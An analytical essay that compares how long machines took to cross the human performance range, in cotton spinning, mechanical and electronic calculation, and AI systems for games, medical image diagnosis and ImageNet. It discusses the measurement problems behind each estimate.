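The fourth column of the table shows that the early machines were much slower per spindle than a hand wheel. The wheel's spindle produced eight hanks a day, while each spindle on a jenny produced only 1.6, a fifth as much. Maw and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the finer yarn that some of the machines made, and partly to the difficulty of reproducing how a spinner's fingers drew and twisted the fibres. Threads also broke more often, and someone had to stop and mend them. The jenny still produced more than a hand spinner because it had sixteen spindles.

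The gap remained two generations later, in the early 1830s, when a throstle spindle made 4.5 hanks a day and a mule spindle made 3. But the machines were spinning finer yarn, which would have slowed a hand spinner too. The historian Harold Catling estimated that a pound of 80s took 42 days by hand, or less than two hanks a day. A hand spinner's rate for 40s would lie between that rate and eight, so by the 1830s a mule spindle may have been about as fast as a person at the same grade of yarn, some fifty years after the mule's invention.

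Counting spindles can therefore lead to large errors. Maw and colleagues cite a historian who assumed that a worker with an 80-spindle jenny made eighty times as much yarn as a worker with a wheel. Inventors also overestimated future output per worker. In 1772 Arkwright expected that each worker in his new mill would soon make a thousand hanks a day. Water-frame workers in that decade made about 51, and in the early 1830s workers on the best machines still made fewer than a thousand.

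Several improvements helped close the gap. Between the 1790s and the early 1830s, the output of a mule worker rose almost sixfold. The average mule had 76 percent more spindles, each worker looked after 39 percent more mules, and each spindle produced 140 percent more yarn, mainly because the machines ran faster. According to *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, a conference paper based on the accounts of fourteen firms, output rose fastest among mule spinners between 1790 and 1815.

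### The quality of the yarn

The spinning jenny made more yarn than the spinning wheel, but of about the same quality. The mule, which appeared in about 1779, fifteen years after the jenny, improved both quantity and quality. *The Steam Revolution* (2021), an article on the history of technology, describes the mule's thread as finer and more regular than most hand spinners could make.

Most hand spinners were less skilled than the best, who, for fine cotton, were probably in India. British spinners didn't make yarn as fine as 80s before the mule, so Catling had to use the experience of Indian workers to estimate that hand spinning took 50,000 hours per 100 pounds. He calculated that Crompton's first mule cut the time to spin a pound of this yarn from 42 working days to less than two, and that a power-assisted mule in 1825 needed little more than an hour per pound.

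Maw and colleagues think these figures exaggerate the effect of the inventions, because 80s was much finer than the average British yarn. That is a good reason not to use them to measure the productivity of the British industry, but Indian spinners are the right comparison for judging when machines overtook the best people at a demanding grade of work. At that grade the mule was more than twenty times as fast from the start. The figures don't show whether its yarn was also as good as the finest Indian yarn, because a count measures only fineness and the best hand spinners spun yarn much finer than 80s.

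The machines also took time to become versatile. Cloth needs strong, tightly twisted thread in one direction but can use softer thread in the other. Jennies were better at making the soft kind, and water-frames mostly made the strong kind. The mule, which came fifteen years after the jenny, could make both in coarse and fine grades, so one type of machine then covered the hand spinner's range of products.

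Replacing the spinner's movements took much longer. The first mules ran entirely by hand. From the 1790s, engines drove some of the motions and the spinner did the rest. Richard Roberts's self-acting mule, which carried out the whole cycle under power, dates from 1824, sixty years after the jenny. Its productivity gains were greatest for yarn coarser than 40s, according to the conference paper on the fourteen firms. People still had to tend the machines, and British factory cotton spinning employed about 185,000 workers in 1850.

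### Cotton gins, musket stocks and shoes

We can date fairly confidently when cotton gins, which separate the fibre from the seeds, finished crossing the range of human performance, but not when they started. *Fall River and Its Industries*, an old local history, states that Eli Whitney's gin of 1793–94 let one man clean a thousand pounds of cotton, against five or six pounds by hand, which would make him at least 165 times as productive. Such round numbers in a celebratory history are somewhat suspect. But even if the thousand pounds is twenty times too high, a man with a gin cleaned about nine times as much as a man without one, which is more than any hand worker could have matched.

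A person using a cotton gin could outperform the best hand worker by 1794 at the latest. The comparison is with bare hands, so it doesn't show whether earlier gins had already made this possible.

In 1886, Wright reported that three workers using machines made 125 to 150 musket stocks a day, or 42 to 50 each, while a worker could make one a day by hand. The machines had therefore passed the best hand worker by 1886, but they could have done so decades earlier.

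The shoe example shows how a change in the product can look like an improvement in speed. A shoemaker spent 54 minutes per pair tracing the customer's feet and carving a wooden form to fit them, or about 90 hours for a hundred customers. The factory bought forms in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs, so this work almost disappeared. This was a large gain in shoes per hour, but the shoemaker might still have been ahead on a measure that included how well a shoe fitted an unusual foot.

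Much of the skill in the shoe factory still came from the workers. Atack and colleagues quote a 1912 description of a machine that trimmed surplus leather with a fast revolving blade. It was faster than a person with a knife, but the operator had to guide the cut by quickly turning the unfinished shoe against the blade. If the operator's hands slipped, the machine could cut into the upper and ruin the shoe.

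### Whether speed came first and quality took decades

Cotton spinning only partly supports the plausible hypothesis that these machines beat everyone on speed as soon as they worked at all, but took decades to do the same on quality, reliability and versatility.

The claim about speed holds if we measure output per worker. The jenny probably exceeded a typical hand spinner from the start and beat the best within about six years. The human range was narrow, with the best spinner making perhaps two or three times as much as an ordinary one, and adding spindles was enough to cross it. But the machines spun each thread more slowly than a person did for half a century or more. A machine that does many things at once may overtake a person in total output long before it can do any one of them as well.

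Quality improved faster than the hypothesis predicts. Fifteen years after the jenny, the mule made better yarn than most hand spinners and could handle a wide variety of yarns. Reliability took longer, since broken threads limited the output of each spindle into the nineteenth century. Replacing a person's hands and judgment took longest. The self-acting mule came sixty years after the jenny, and in the factories of the 1890s, 45 percent of the operations that had a hand counterpart still used no engine power. Atack and colleagues, in a 2020 working paper, list fitting, inspecting and finishing among the jobs that nobody could mechanise at the time, because they required a decision about each piece.

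The short crossing times for speed may also be misleading, because early machines that performed at a beginner's level are likely to be missing from the record. People built and kept records of chess programs that lost to beginners because even a weak program was interesting. But a manufacturer had no use for a spinning machine that produced less than a hand wheel, so few people would have bought one or written down its output. A machine that seems to appear above the human range may have spent years below the top of that range in an inventor's workshop.

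The table lists what the evidence from these cases can support. Some times are measured from a machine's invention because no one recorded when a machine first matched a beginner, so they are not full crossing times.

| Task and measure | Hand work | Machine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning coarse cotton, output per worker | Typical 6–8 hanks a day, best about 16 | About 13 with eight spindles (from 1764), 26 with sixteen (by 1770) | About 6 years from the first jenny, up to 32 if Paul's machine of 1738 had reached beginner level |
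| Spinning cotton, output per spindle | 8 hanks a day for coarse yarn, under 2 for very fine | 1.6 in the 1770s, 3–4.5 in the early 1830s, for coarse to medium yarn | About 50 years or more to match a person at the same grade |
| Spinning cotton, fineness and regularity | Most hand spinners | Better with the mule, about 1779 | 15 years from the jenny to better than most, date of passing the best unknown |
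| Spinning cotton, full cycle under power | Spinner performs every motion | Self-acting mule, 1824 | 60 years from the jenny, with workers still tending the machines |
| Cleaning cotton, output per worker | 5–6 lb | 1,000 lb claimed for Whitney's gin, 1793–94 | Complete by 1794, start unknown |
| Musket stocks, output per worker | 1 a day | 42–50 a day | Complete by 1886, start unknown |
| Over 600 manufactured goods, total labour time | Older workshops, mostly before the 1890s | About one-seventh of the hand time in the 1890s | Unknown, since the study has no figures in between |

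## Machines that replaced mental arithmetic

Arithmetic is easier to time than spinning because everyone can agree on when a sum is finished and whether it is right. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 devices, up to the computers of 2006, with a person working on paper. Over the nineteenth century, clerks with machines gradually became faster than clerks with pencils. Then, in less than ten years around the Second World War, machines working alone went from slower than a clerk with a pencil to faster than anyone.

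### A person with a pencil as the unit

Nordhaus sets the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one. This person adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. One of his ways of combining the two operations is a formula from Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose book supplied the early chess rating. It counts seven additions for every multiplication, so eight operations take

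7 × 7 + 80 = 129 seconds

or about 16 seconds each. Multiplication accounts for most of that time. If we ignore the credit the formula also gives for memory and longer numbers, a machine that added instantly but multiplied no faster than a person would score only 1.6 (129 divided by 80).

The unit is an estimate based on a calculator maker's booklet, Moravec's figures and Nordhaus's own tests. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus allowed ten seconds for the addition and two minutes for the multiplication, which makes the person about a third slower. The difference hardly matters for a total gain in the trillions, but it can change the date at which an early machine caught up with an ordinary person.

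### Wheels, levers and keys

Blaise Pascal built the oldest surviving calculating machine in 1642, which added with interlocking wheels. Nobody seems to have recorded how fast a person could work it. Nordhaus counts only 53 calculating machines of any kind made by 1800.

Thomas de Colmar patented the arithmometer, which could add, subtract, multiply and divide, in 1820. The operator had to set every digit with a slider and, on later models, turn a crank to enter the number, according to the Collection of Historical Scientific Instruments' *arithmometer (arithmomètre)*. History-Computer's *4 Facts about the Arithmometer of Thomas de Colmar* states that series production began only in about 1851. Nordhaus tried a variant and gave up after an hour without completing one addition. Insurance companies and scientists evidently did better, but his experience suggests that a beginner would have been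 quicker with a pencil.

The number of early calculating machines is uncertain. Nordhaus mentions 500 arithmometers by 1865, but his production table lists only 330 calculators of all kinds by 1870.

In the mid-1880s, Dorr Felt and William Burroughs designed machines with keys, which made entering numbers much faster. Total production rose from about 1,500 machines by 1890 to 910,000 by 1920. Most could only add, but addition made up an estimated 95 percent of accounting work in businesses and banks, according to a text from the period available on *Jaap's Mechanical Calculators Page*.

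A machine could be much faster than pencil and paper at addition but slower at multiplication. The 2001 draft gives the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 about three seconds for an addition and 100 seconds for a multiplication, which took 80 seconds on paper. Nordhaus assumed that operators of such machines multiplied by repeated addition. The Millionaire, a Swiss machine that the draft dates to 1895, took two seconds to add and 20 to multiply, so its user was about four times as fast as a person with a pencil at both.

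### The 1909 test

The Burroughs company published its own comparison in 1909. A clerk earning eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand. With a Burroughs machine, the same clerk took a minute and a half. The company quoted a former president of Harvard as saying that nobody should be employed at a task a machine can perform.

As with the spinning machines, this was assisted performance. The clerk still read each number and pressed the keys, so the machine had not crossed the human range on its own.

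Some of the saving was in writing rather than arithmetic. Engineering's *The Burroughs Adding and Listing-Machine* (1907) describes how the machine printed the whole column as well as the total. A clerk with a pencil had to write out every figure. Burroughs was also advertising its product, and the passage doesn't say how many clerks or trials the result was based on. A contest in Tokyo 37 years later gives another reason to suspect that the sixfold figure was optimistic.

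### The abacus against the electric calculator

In November 1946, the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest between Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator from Japan's postal savings bureau, and Private Thomas Wood, who used an electric calculator. The army had chosen Wood through an arithmetic contest as its most expert operator in Japan. *The Japanese Abacus* (Kojima, 1954) gives the fullest account, including the times and errors for each heat.

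Matsuzaki won four of the five events. He averaged about 75 seconds over two heats to add fifty numbers of three to six digits, while Wood averaged about 117. Matsuzaki also won subtraction, division and a mixed set of problems, and Wood won multiplication. Each man got 40 of 45 problems right in the three events for which the book lists correct answers for every heat. The electric calculator therefore gave Wood no advantage in accuracy, presumably because he could still press a wrong key.

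The source is good but not perfect. Matsuzaki himself supplied the table of results. It names Wood the winner of the first multiplication heat but lists him as 37 seconds slower with the same number of correct answers, so it probably contains a misprint. A newspaper caption, *Ancient Machine Wins*, gives the abacus an average lead of about 30 seconds over all the problems, but the average from the table is about 17 seconds. The accounts also differ by a day on the date. None of this casts doubt on the addition result, where Matsuzaki won both heats by more than half a minute.

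We can place both men on Nordhaus's scale. Adding fifty numbers takes 49 additions. At seven seconds each, a person with a pencil would need 343 seconds. Matsuzaki was therefore about 4.6 times as fast, close to Nordhaus's estimate of 4.5, and Wood was 2.9 times as fast. Nordhaus says that the fifty numbers contained about as many digits as the column in the Burroughs test. If so, an eight-dollar clerk in 1909 finished the same amount of work sooner than the army's best operator did in 1946, which is hard to believe.

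Most abacus users were much slower than Matsuzaki. Japan licensed operators in three grades, and Kojima reports that an average teenager could reach the lowest by practicing an hour a day for six months, and the highest after about another year and a half. Nordhaus estimated from the examination requirements that operators in the lowest grade were only about 10 percent faster than people using a pencil. Matsuzaki claimed that even these operators could keep up with an electric calculator at adding and subtracting. Both can be true only if many people who passed were far above the minimum standard.

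Matsuzaki used a tool, the abacus, but some Japanese experts calculated without one by picturing an abacus and moving the beads in their heads. In 1952 a master named Yoshio Kojima added ten ten-digit numbers this way in 13.6 seconds, or about 1.5 seconds per addition. This was the same pace as Matsuzaki's, but with numbers about twice as long. Kojima also solved fifty division problems in 78.4 seconds.

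### Machines without an operator at the keys

Between 1938 and 1946, engineers built machines that could carry out a series of operations from punched tape or wiring prepared in advance, so a person no longer had to enter each step. The German engineer Konrad Zuse built several of these machines, and from the second one on he used relays, which are electrically operated switches. The Harvard Mark I was also electromechanical, while ENIAC, which Nordhaus calls the first electronic automatic computer, used vacuum tubes.

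The table compares the machines with people. The machine times are converted from the operations per second in the 2001 draft, and the contest times come from Kojima's heats. The numbers being calculated differed in length, so only large differences in time mean much.

| Year | Who or what did the sum | Seconds per addition | Seconds per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Person with pencil and paper | 7 | 80 |
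| 1905 | Clerk with a Burroughs Model 9 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 1938 | Zuse's first machine | 10 | 100 |
| 1939 | Zuse's second machine | 1 | 10 |
| 1941 | Zuse's third machine | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 1944 | Harvard Mark I | 0.3 | 6 |
| 1946 | Wood with an electric calculator | 2.4 | 16–28 |
| 1946 | Matsuzaki with an abacus | 1.5 | 16–27 |
| 1946 | ENIAC | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| 1952 | Yoshio Kojima, in his head | 1.5 | 1.6 (for a division) |

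Zuse's first machine was slower than an ordinary person with a pencil. Three years later, his third machine was more than twice as fast at addition as the best people in the table. The relay machines may still have been slower than Yoshio Kojima at short problems, since he needed only 1.6 seconds for a division. ENIAC added thousands of times as fast as he did and could do hundreds of multiplications in the time he took to do one division.

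### The break in the trend

The typical calculating machine scores 6.5 on Nordhaus's scale in the late nineteenth century, 17.8 in 1900–1939, 1,670 in the 1940s, and 118,000 in the 1950s. A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, although it can't rule out the years on either side. Before 1945, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by less than one percent a year, too little to distinguish from no change. In the following decade it fell by about 36 percent a year.

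Part of the jump comes from a change in what the scale measures. Nordhaus rated the early machines as people used them, so their scores include the time an operator needed to enter the numbers. The scores of electronic computers mostly leave that time out. But this change can explain only a single jump, and the machines kept improving rapidly for the next sixty years.

Nordhaus found that computing improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion from 1850 to 2006, depending on the measure. Speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, the number of calculations a dollar could buy by about 7 trillion after inflation, and the number an hour's wages could buy by about 73 trillion.

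The measures of performance changed several times, from addition times to modern test programs, so errors could have built up. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run additions and multiplications directly on a personal computer. In this test, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on his scale.

The figures from before 1945 are much less reliable. Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 pre-1940 devices he found, and estimates for the same early machine varied by as much as a factor of three. The best abacus user was only about 4.6 times as fast as a person with a pencil, so a threefold error could move a machine across most of the human range.

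### Two crossing times

People using calculators took generations to cross the range of human performance. The arithmometer of 1820 is a reasonable starting point because it was the first calculator to sell in any number, though nobody timed a beginner using it. By 1895 a person with a Millionaire was about four times as fast as an ordinary person with a pencil, and probably faster than the best clerk working on paper. The crossing took 75 years if it ended then, or 89 if it ended with the sixfold lead in the Burroughs test in 1909. Counting from 1851, when the arithmometer went into series production, shortens it to between 44 and 58 years, while counting from Pascal's machine lengthens it to more than 250.

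All these figures compare machine users with people who worked on paper. Machine users had still not overtaken an abacus champion at addition in 1946, 126 years after Thomas's patent.

Machines working without human assistance took three to eight years to cross the human range. The crossing began in 1938, when Zuse's first machine worked at about a beginner's speed. It ended in 1941 if we count only addition, or by 1946, with ENIAC, if we include multiplication and division. The start date is less certain, because Nordhaus couldn't find reliable data on Zuse's first two machines. The crossing could also be said to start with the Scheutz difference engine, which the draft dates to 1857. It took five seconds per addition and needed a person only to turn its handle. That would make the crossing more than eighty years long, but the engine could only build up mathematical tables by repeated addition,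 a much narrower task than arithmetic in general.

The two crossing times differ so much because the speed of an assisted calculation is limited by how fast a person can enter the numbers. The fifty numbers in the Tokyo contest contained roughly 225 digits, so Wood was entering about two digits a second. Even if his calculator had added instantly, he would have needed most of his two minutes to press the keys. This is why the time for an addition fell only from about 3.3 seconds to 2.4 in the forty years of engineering after the Burroughs Model 9, even with an expert operator.

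The operator's speed also limited Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator, which counted the US census of 1890. In a government test, it processed about one card every two seconds, because the operator had to place each card and press a grid of pins onto it.

Once machines could take their numbers and instructions from tape or memory, their speed depended on their switches, and engineers soon replaced relays with much faster vacuum tubes. ENIAC could have done the 49 additions of the Tokyo contest in a hundredth of a second. But someone would first have had to put the fifty numbers into a form it could read, and for a single column of figures that might have taken longer than adding them on an abacus. The short crossing time covers only the calculation, not this preparation.

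### Why machines left people so far behind

Educated people had long regarded mathematics and logic as the height of human intellect, according to *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (Weber, 2021), an article from the Computer History Museum. Both turned out to be among the easiest abilities to mechanise. The mathematician Claude Shannon realised that connected on/off switches could carry out logical operations, from which arithmetic can be built. Within about a decade, electronic computers were replacing the people whose job title had been "computer".

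Arithmetic suits switches because people had already reduced it to a short list of exact rules. A clerk can add a column of any length knowing only how to add two digits and when to carry one. Abacus users had turned these rules into finger movements, so that, as Kojima puts it, the answer forms itself on the board with very little mental effort. Engineers building adding machines could work from these known rules, whereas the builders of spinning machines had to work out how to imitate a spinner's touch.

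Arithmetic work was hard for people mainly because it was long and dull. A president of the Burroughs company said that bookkeeping before the adding machine had required an extraordinary capacity for sustained concentration. A machine works as well on the ten-thousandth addition as on the first, and its advantage over people grows as the numbers get longer. The Japanese committee that examined abacus operators found that the best operators outperformed electric calculators at multiplication and division when a problem had up to about ten digits in total, matched them at ten to twelve, and fell further behind with each additional digit.

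Speed also has no maximum score. A program that sorts photographs can't do better than getting all of them right, but a machine that adds faster than anyone alive can still become a billion times faster. A gain of 2 trillion times is about 41 doublings, compared with just over two doublings between an ordinary person with a pencil and Matsuzaki with his abacus.

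## AI in games and image recognition

A game program's strength can be measured only by its results against opponents, whereas the speed of addition can be timed directly. The date a program passed the best human therefore depends on who played it, how often and under what rules. Image recognition has a related difficulty, because few people practise sorting photographs, so researchers have to decide whose performance counts as good.

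### English draughts

The first draughts program ran in 1951. In February 1956, Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated one on television that could easily beat novices, according to a book by Jonathan Schaeffer excerpted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner level to about 1956, or 1961 at the latest, and superhuman level to 1994. By these dates, AI took 33 to 38 years to cross the human range.

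For more than 25 years of that time, researchers largely ignored draughts, after a 1962 game convinced many people that computers had solved it. In that game, Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut championship, and when Schaeffer checked the game with his own program decades later, he found bad mistakes on both sides. Nealey won the rematch, and in 1966 Samuel's program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world title. Yet when Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding agency in 1992 why it had refused him a grant, an official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

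Schaeffer's team started its checkers program, Chinook, in 1989. Chinook lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992. It took the title from him in 1994, when he withdrew after six drawn games because he had cancer. The University of Alberta considers Chinook's superiority clear only from 1996. But Tinsley was so far ahead of other players that he had lost only five games in the four decades before the 1992 match. Chinook had already finished second to him in the 1990 US championship, so without Tinsley, it might have finished crossing the human range several years earlier.

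Checkers programs crossed the range of human performance in about fifteen years of serious work, not counting the years between 1966, when Samuel's program lost its matches, and the start of Chinook.

### Go

A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones needed for an even contest measures the gap between two players. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, uses these handicaps to put games between people and programs on one scale. Amateur grades run from 30 kyu, a beginner, down to 1 kyu and then up through the dan grades. The site counts each amateur grade as one stone and each professional grade as a third of a stone. On this scale, a top professional is about 38 stones better than a beginner.

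At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals each gave the Go program HandTalk an eleven-stone handicap. Two of them lost, which puts HandTalk at about 6 kyu. In March 2012 the program Zen received four stones from Masaki Takemiya, a professional of the highest grade, and won, which puts it between 5 and 6 dan. Programs had therefore gained about ten stones in fourteen years, or 0.7 a year. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that improvements in this and other kinds of software were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over time.

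Programs then stayed at about the same level for three years. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, another top-grade professional, lost to one program that started with four handicap stones and beat another that started with three. A year later AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol with no handicap. Programs had therefore gained at least three and a half stones in a year, which would have taken five years at the earlier rate of 0.7 stones a year. But if they had kept improving at that earlier rate after 2012, they would have reached the top professional grade in about 2017. On this measure, much of AlphaGo's jump made up for the stall before it.

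The trend depends heavily on how strong HandTalk was in the 1990s. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur ranked only 5 kyu, gave it twenty stones and won, after playing many games to learn its weaknesses. According to computer-go.info, such practice can improve a person's results against a program by nine stones or more. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* also reports that very strong players beat programs in 1998 while giving them handicaps of 25 to 30 stones. Judging by those games, programs were still near beginner level in 1998 and took about nineteen years to cross the human range.

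Grace's estimate of more than thirty years is based on guesses that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. Her longer estimate may still be better, because a beginner playing a program for the first time would not know the weaknesses that practised opponents exploited.

Grace dates the end of the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Three games are too few to establish a rating, but by October a newer version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Assuming that results against one opponent carry over to another, the newer version should have won more than half its games against Ke if the May version would have won more than 11 percent.

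Go programs improved for several reasons. Programmers began working on Go full time in about 1990, and a Taiwanese foundation offered over a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap, though nobody won it before the sponsorship ended in 2001. Faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method let them use the extra power. From late 2014, programmers added deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on examples. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* points out that deep learning was already improving Go programs before AlphaGo, which makes AlphaGo's jump slightly smaller, but still a jump. AlphaGo also ran on about 1,200 processors in its first professional match, while programs at one event a year earlier had used two-core laptops.

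### Poker and *Jeopardy!*

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that programs took eighteen years, from 1997 to 2015, to cross the human range in limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It starts the count with Loki, a program that already played better than average. In 1984, a program called ORAC mostly lost to champions, but Ellis judges that it was probably better than a first-time player. If so, programs had entered the human range by 1984 and took at least 31 years to cross it.

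Ellis's eighteen-year count ends with Cepheus, which the University of Alberta designed to be unbeatable, a stricter test than surpassing the best human. Polaris, which the same university developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, although it narrowly lost to two others. Ending the count with Polaris would cut it to about ten years. The count also starts and ends with different contests, since Loki played several opponents at a table and Cepheus played one.

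Cepheus improved by working through the game repeatedly and calculating how much better it would have done with a different action at each decision. Over many rounds it shifted towards the actions that would have done better. In no-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, a program called Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017. Pluribus did the same at six-player tables in 2019, so a single date for poker would leave out the differences between versions of the game.

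Contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* can choose not to answer, so IBM tracked both the share of questions its program Watson answered and the share of those answers that were right. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare shows both measures improving from 2007 to 2010, when Watson reached the range of the best human players. In February 2011, it beat the show's two top champions, Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*.

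The chart in the lecture compares Watson only with the best players. If the 2007 version was worse than an ordinary viewer, Watson crossed the whole human range in about four years, much less than the decade AI Impacts assumed. Watson also won partly because it reacted quickly. An opponent quoted by Information Today said it "couldn't be beaten on speed".

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. A diagnostic program is scored on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. A program can raise its sensitivity by flagging more photographs, but this usually causes more false alarms. The table shows the figures Johnson collected in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

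| Who or what made the diagnosis | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82 | 95 |
| Program, 1996 | 88.4 | 83.5 |
| Program, 2007 | 86 | 77 |
| Program, 2013 | 97 | 59 |
| Program, 2016 | 94 | 72 |
| Google's program, late 2016 | 97.5 | 93.4 |

Johnson concludes that programs took around ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates are twenty years apart. Google's program performed about as well as eight ophthalmologists in the same study, though its specificity was slightly below the average for the fourteen. Since the 1996 program was already close to expert level, the case covers only the top of the human range.

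Here too, whether AI outperforms experts depends on which experts are chosen. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* describes a study in which a program was significantly more accurate than general ophthalmologists but performed about as well as retina specialists. With the program's help, the specialists began to do better than the program alone.

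One strong result did not mean that every program had reached expert level. Retinal Physician reports a comparison of seven programs on more than 300,000 photographs of US veterans' eyes. Their sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent, and most did no better than human graders.

### StarCraft and the speed of AlphaStar

StarCraft players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that programs took about 21 years to cross the range. The count starts in 1998, when the game came out, because people who write StarCraft programs thought a program could have beaten a novice from then on. It ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by five games to none. AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, so the estimate covers two different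 games.

MaNa had placed about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so beating him didn't show that AlphaStar was better than every human player. Korzekwa's table labels AlphaStar "superhuman", which implies that it had finished crossing the human range, but the summary puts it at a "high professional" level, which implies that it hadn't. Korzekwa kept the "superhuman" label in a March 2021 update.

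The match conditions were also in dispute. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and in the second game it averaged 180 actions a minute against MaNa's 270. Its peak rate over five seconds was also lower, at 495 actions a minute against 615. On these figures, AlphaStar seemed to have no advantage in speed.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) compared the actions MaNa and AlphaStar took when each was acting fastest. MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he switched rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, whereas AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where each command moved or aimed a particular unit. In matches between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of a person exceeding 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions, without a misplaced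 click. Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the result.

AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game hides from both players. A person sees one screenful at a time and has to use actions to move the view. In January 2019 DeepMind tried a version with a restricted view, and MaNa beat it by exploiting how poorly it handled its units. That version had trained for half as long as the ones that beat him, so the restricted view may not have been the only reason it lost.

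Later that year, DeepMind entered a slower version with a restricted view on the game's European servers. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it placed in the top 0.15 percent of the region's 90,000 players but still fell short of the very best. Under these conditions, AI had not yet crossed the full human range in StarCraft by 2019, so the crossing time is at least 21 years.

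### ImageNet and the missing beginner

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known test, a person or program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. The best program in the first annual contest, in 2010, got 28.2 percent of the photographs wrong.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its estimate of a beginner's level on five people, made up of its researchers and a few friends, who took the test with no time limit. They scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81 percent, or 19 percent wrong. In 2012, a program called AlexNet got only 15.3 percent wrong. For a trained person's level, AI Impacts used the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred photographs. That person got 5.1 percent wrong. A program reached 4.5 percent in 2015, so crossing the human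 range took three years.

Ellis starts from the same 5.1 percent error rate but treats it as average human performance, and puts a beginner at about twice as many errors. By this measure, programs took four years to cross the human range. They reached beginner level in 2013, matched the average in 2015, and became superhuman in 2017, when they made half as many errors as the annotator.

| Milestone | AI Impacts | Ellis |
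|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 19% wrong, passed in 2012 | About 10% wrong, reached in 2013 |
| The annotator's 5.1% wrong | Trained human, passed in 2015 | Average human, passed in 2015 |
| Superhuman | 2015 | Half the annotator's error rate, 2017 |
| Crossing time | 3 years | 4 years |

AI Impacts and Ellis reach similar totals but disagree about both ends of the range. Combining AI Impacts' start with Ellis's end gives five years, while Ellis's start and AI Impacts' end give two. The start also depends on which of the five volunteers is treated as the beginner, and a different choice could move it a year in either direction. The weakest volunteer got 26 percent wrong, the same as the winning program in 2011, while the strongest got 11 percent wrong, which AlexNet didn't match.

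The top of the human range comes from one person who labeled 1,500 photographs. With a sample that small, the annotator's true error rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 6 percent. The program that AI Impacts used to date superhuman performance falls within that margin. Another result from December 2015, at 3.6 percent, is below it, so the small sample doesn't change the year. But people often made mistakes on fine distinctions such as dog breeds, and more practice would probably have helped. Nobody has trained for years on ImageNet the way professionals train at Go, so nobody knows how well a person could do.

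### What separates the slow crossings from the fast ones

The table brings the cases together. Several of the times cover only part of the human range.

| Task | Start of the count | End of the count | Years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Chinook takes the title, 1994 | 33–38 | Tinsley withdrew after six draws |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, 2017 | Over 30 | Early strength is a guess |
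| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | About 21, unfinished | Unequal speed and view, two different games |
| Limit hold 'em | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 | Starts partway up and ends beyond the best human |
| *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level, about 2008 | Watson beats the champions, 2011 | 2–3 | No date for beginner level |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | About expert level, 2016 | 20 by the dates, "around ten" in the summary | Covers only the top of the range |
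| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 or 2013 | Trained person, 2015, or half that error rate, 2017 | 2–5 | Five beginners and one trained person |

Serious effort explains some of the difference. Chinook took the draughts title five years after its developers started work, and AlphaStar beat MaNa about two years after DeepMind announced its StarCraft project. But both teams could build on earlier research, and companies may prefer problems that already look solvable. Effort didn't always bring quick results. Chess took about half a century even though researchers gave it much more attention than draughts.

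The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how wide that range is. ImageNet's trained annotator had practised on a few hundred photographs, and a Go player with that little experience would still be close to a beginner. The short time for *Jeopardy!* covers only the distance between champions. The roughly six months between AI's first win over a Go professional in an even game and its defeat of Lee Sedol also covered only the top of the range.

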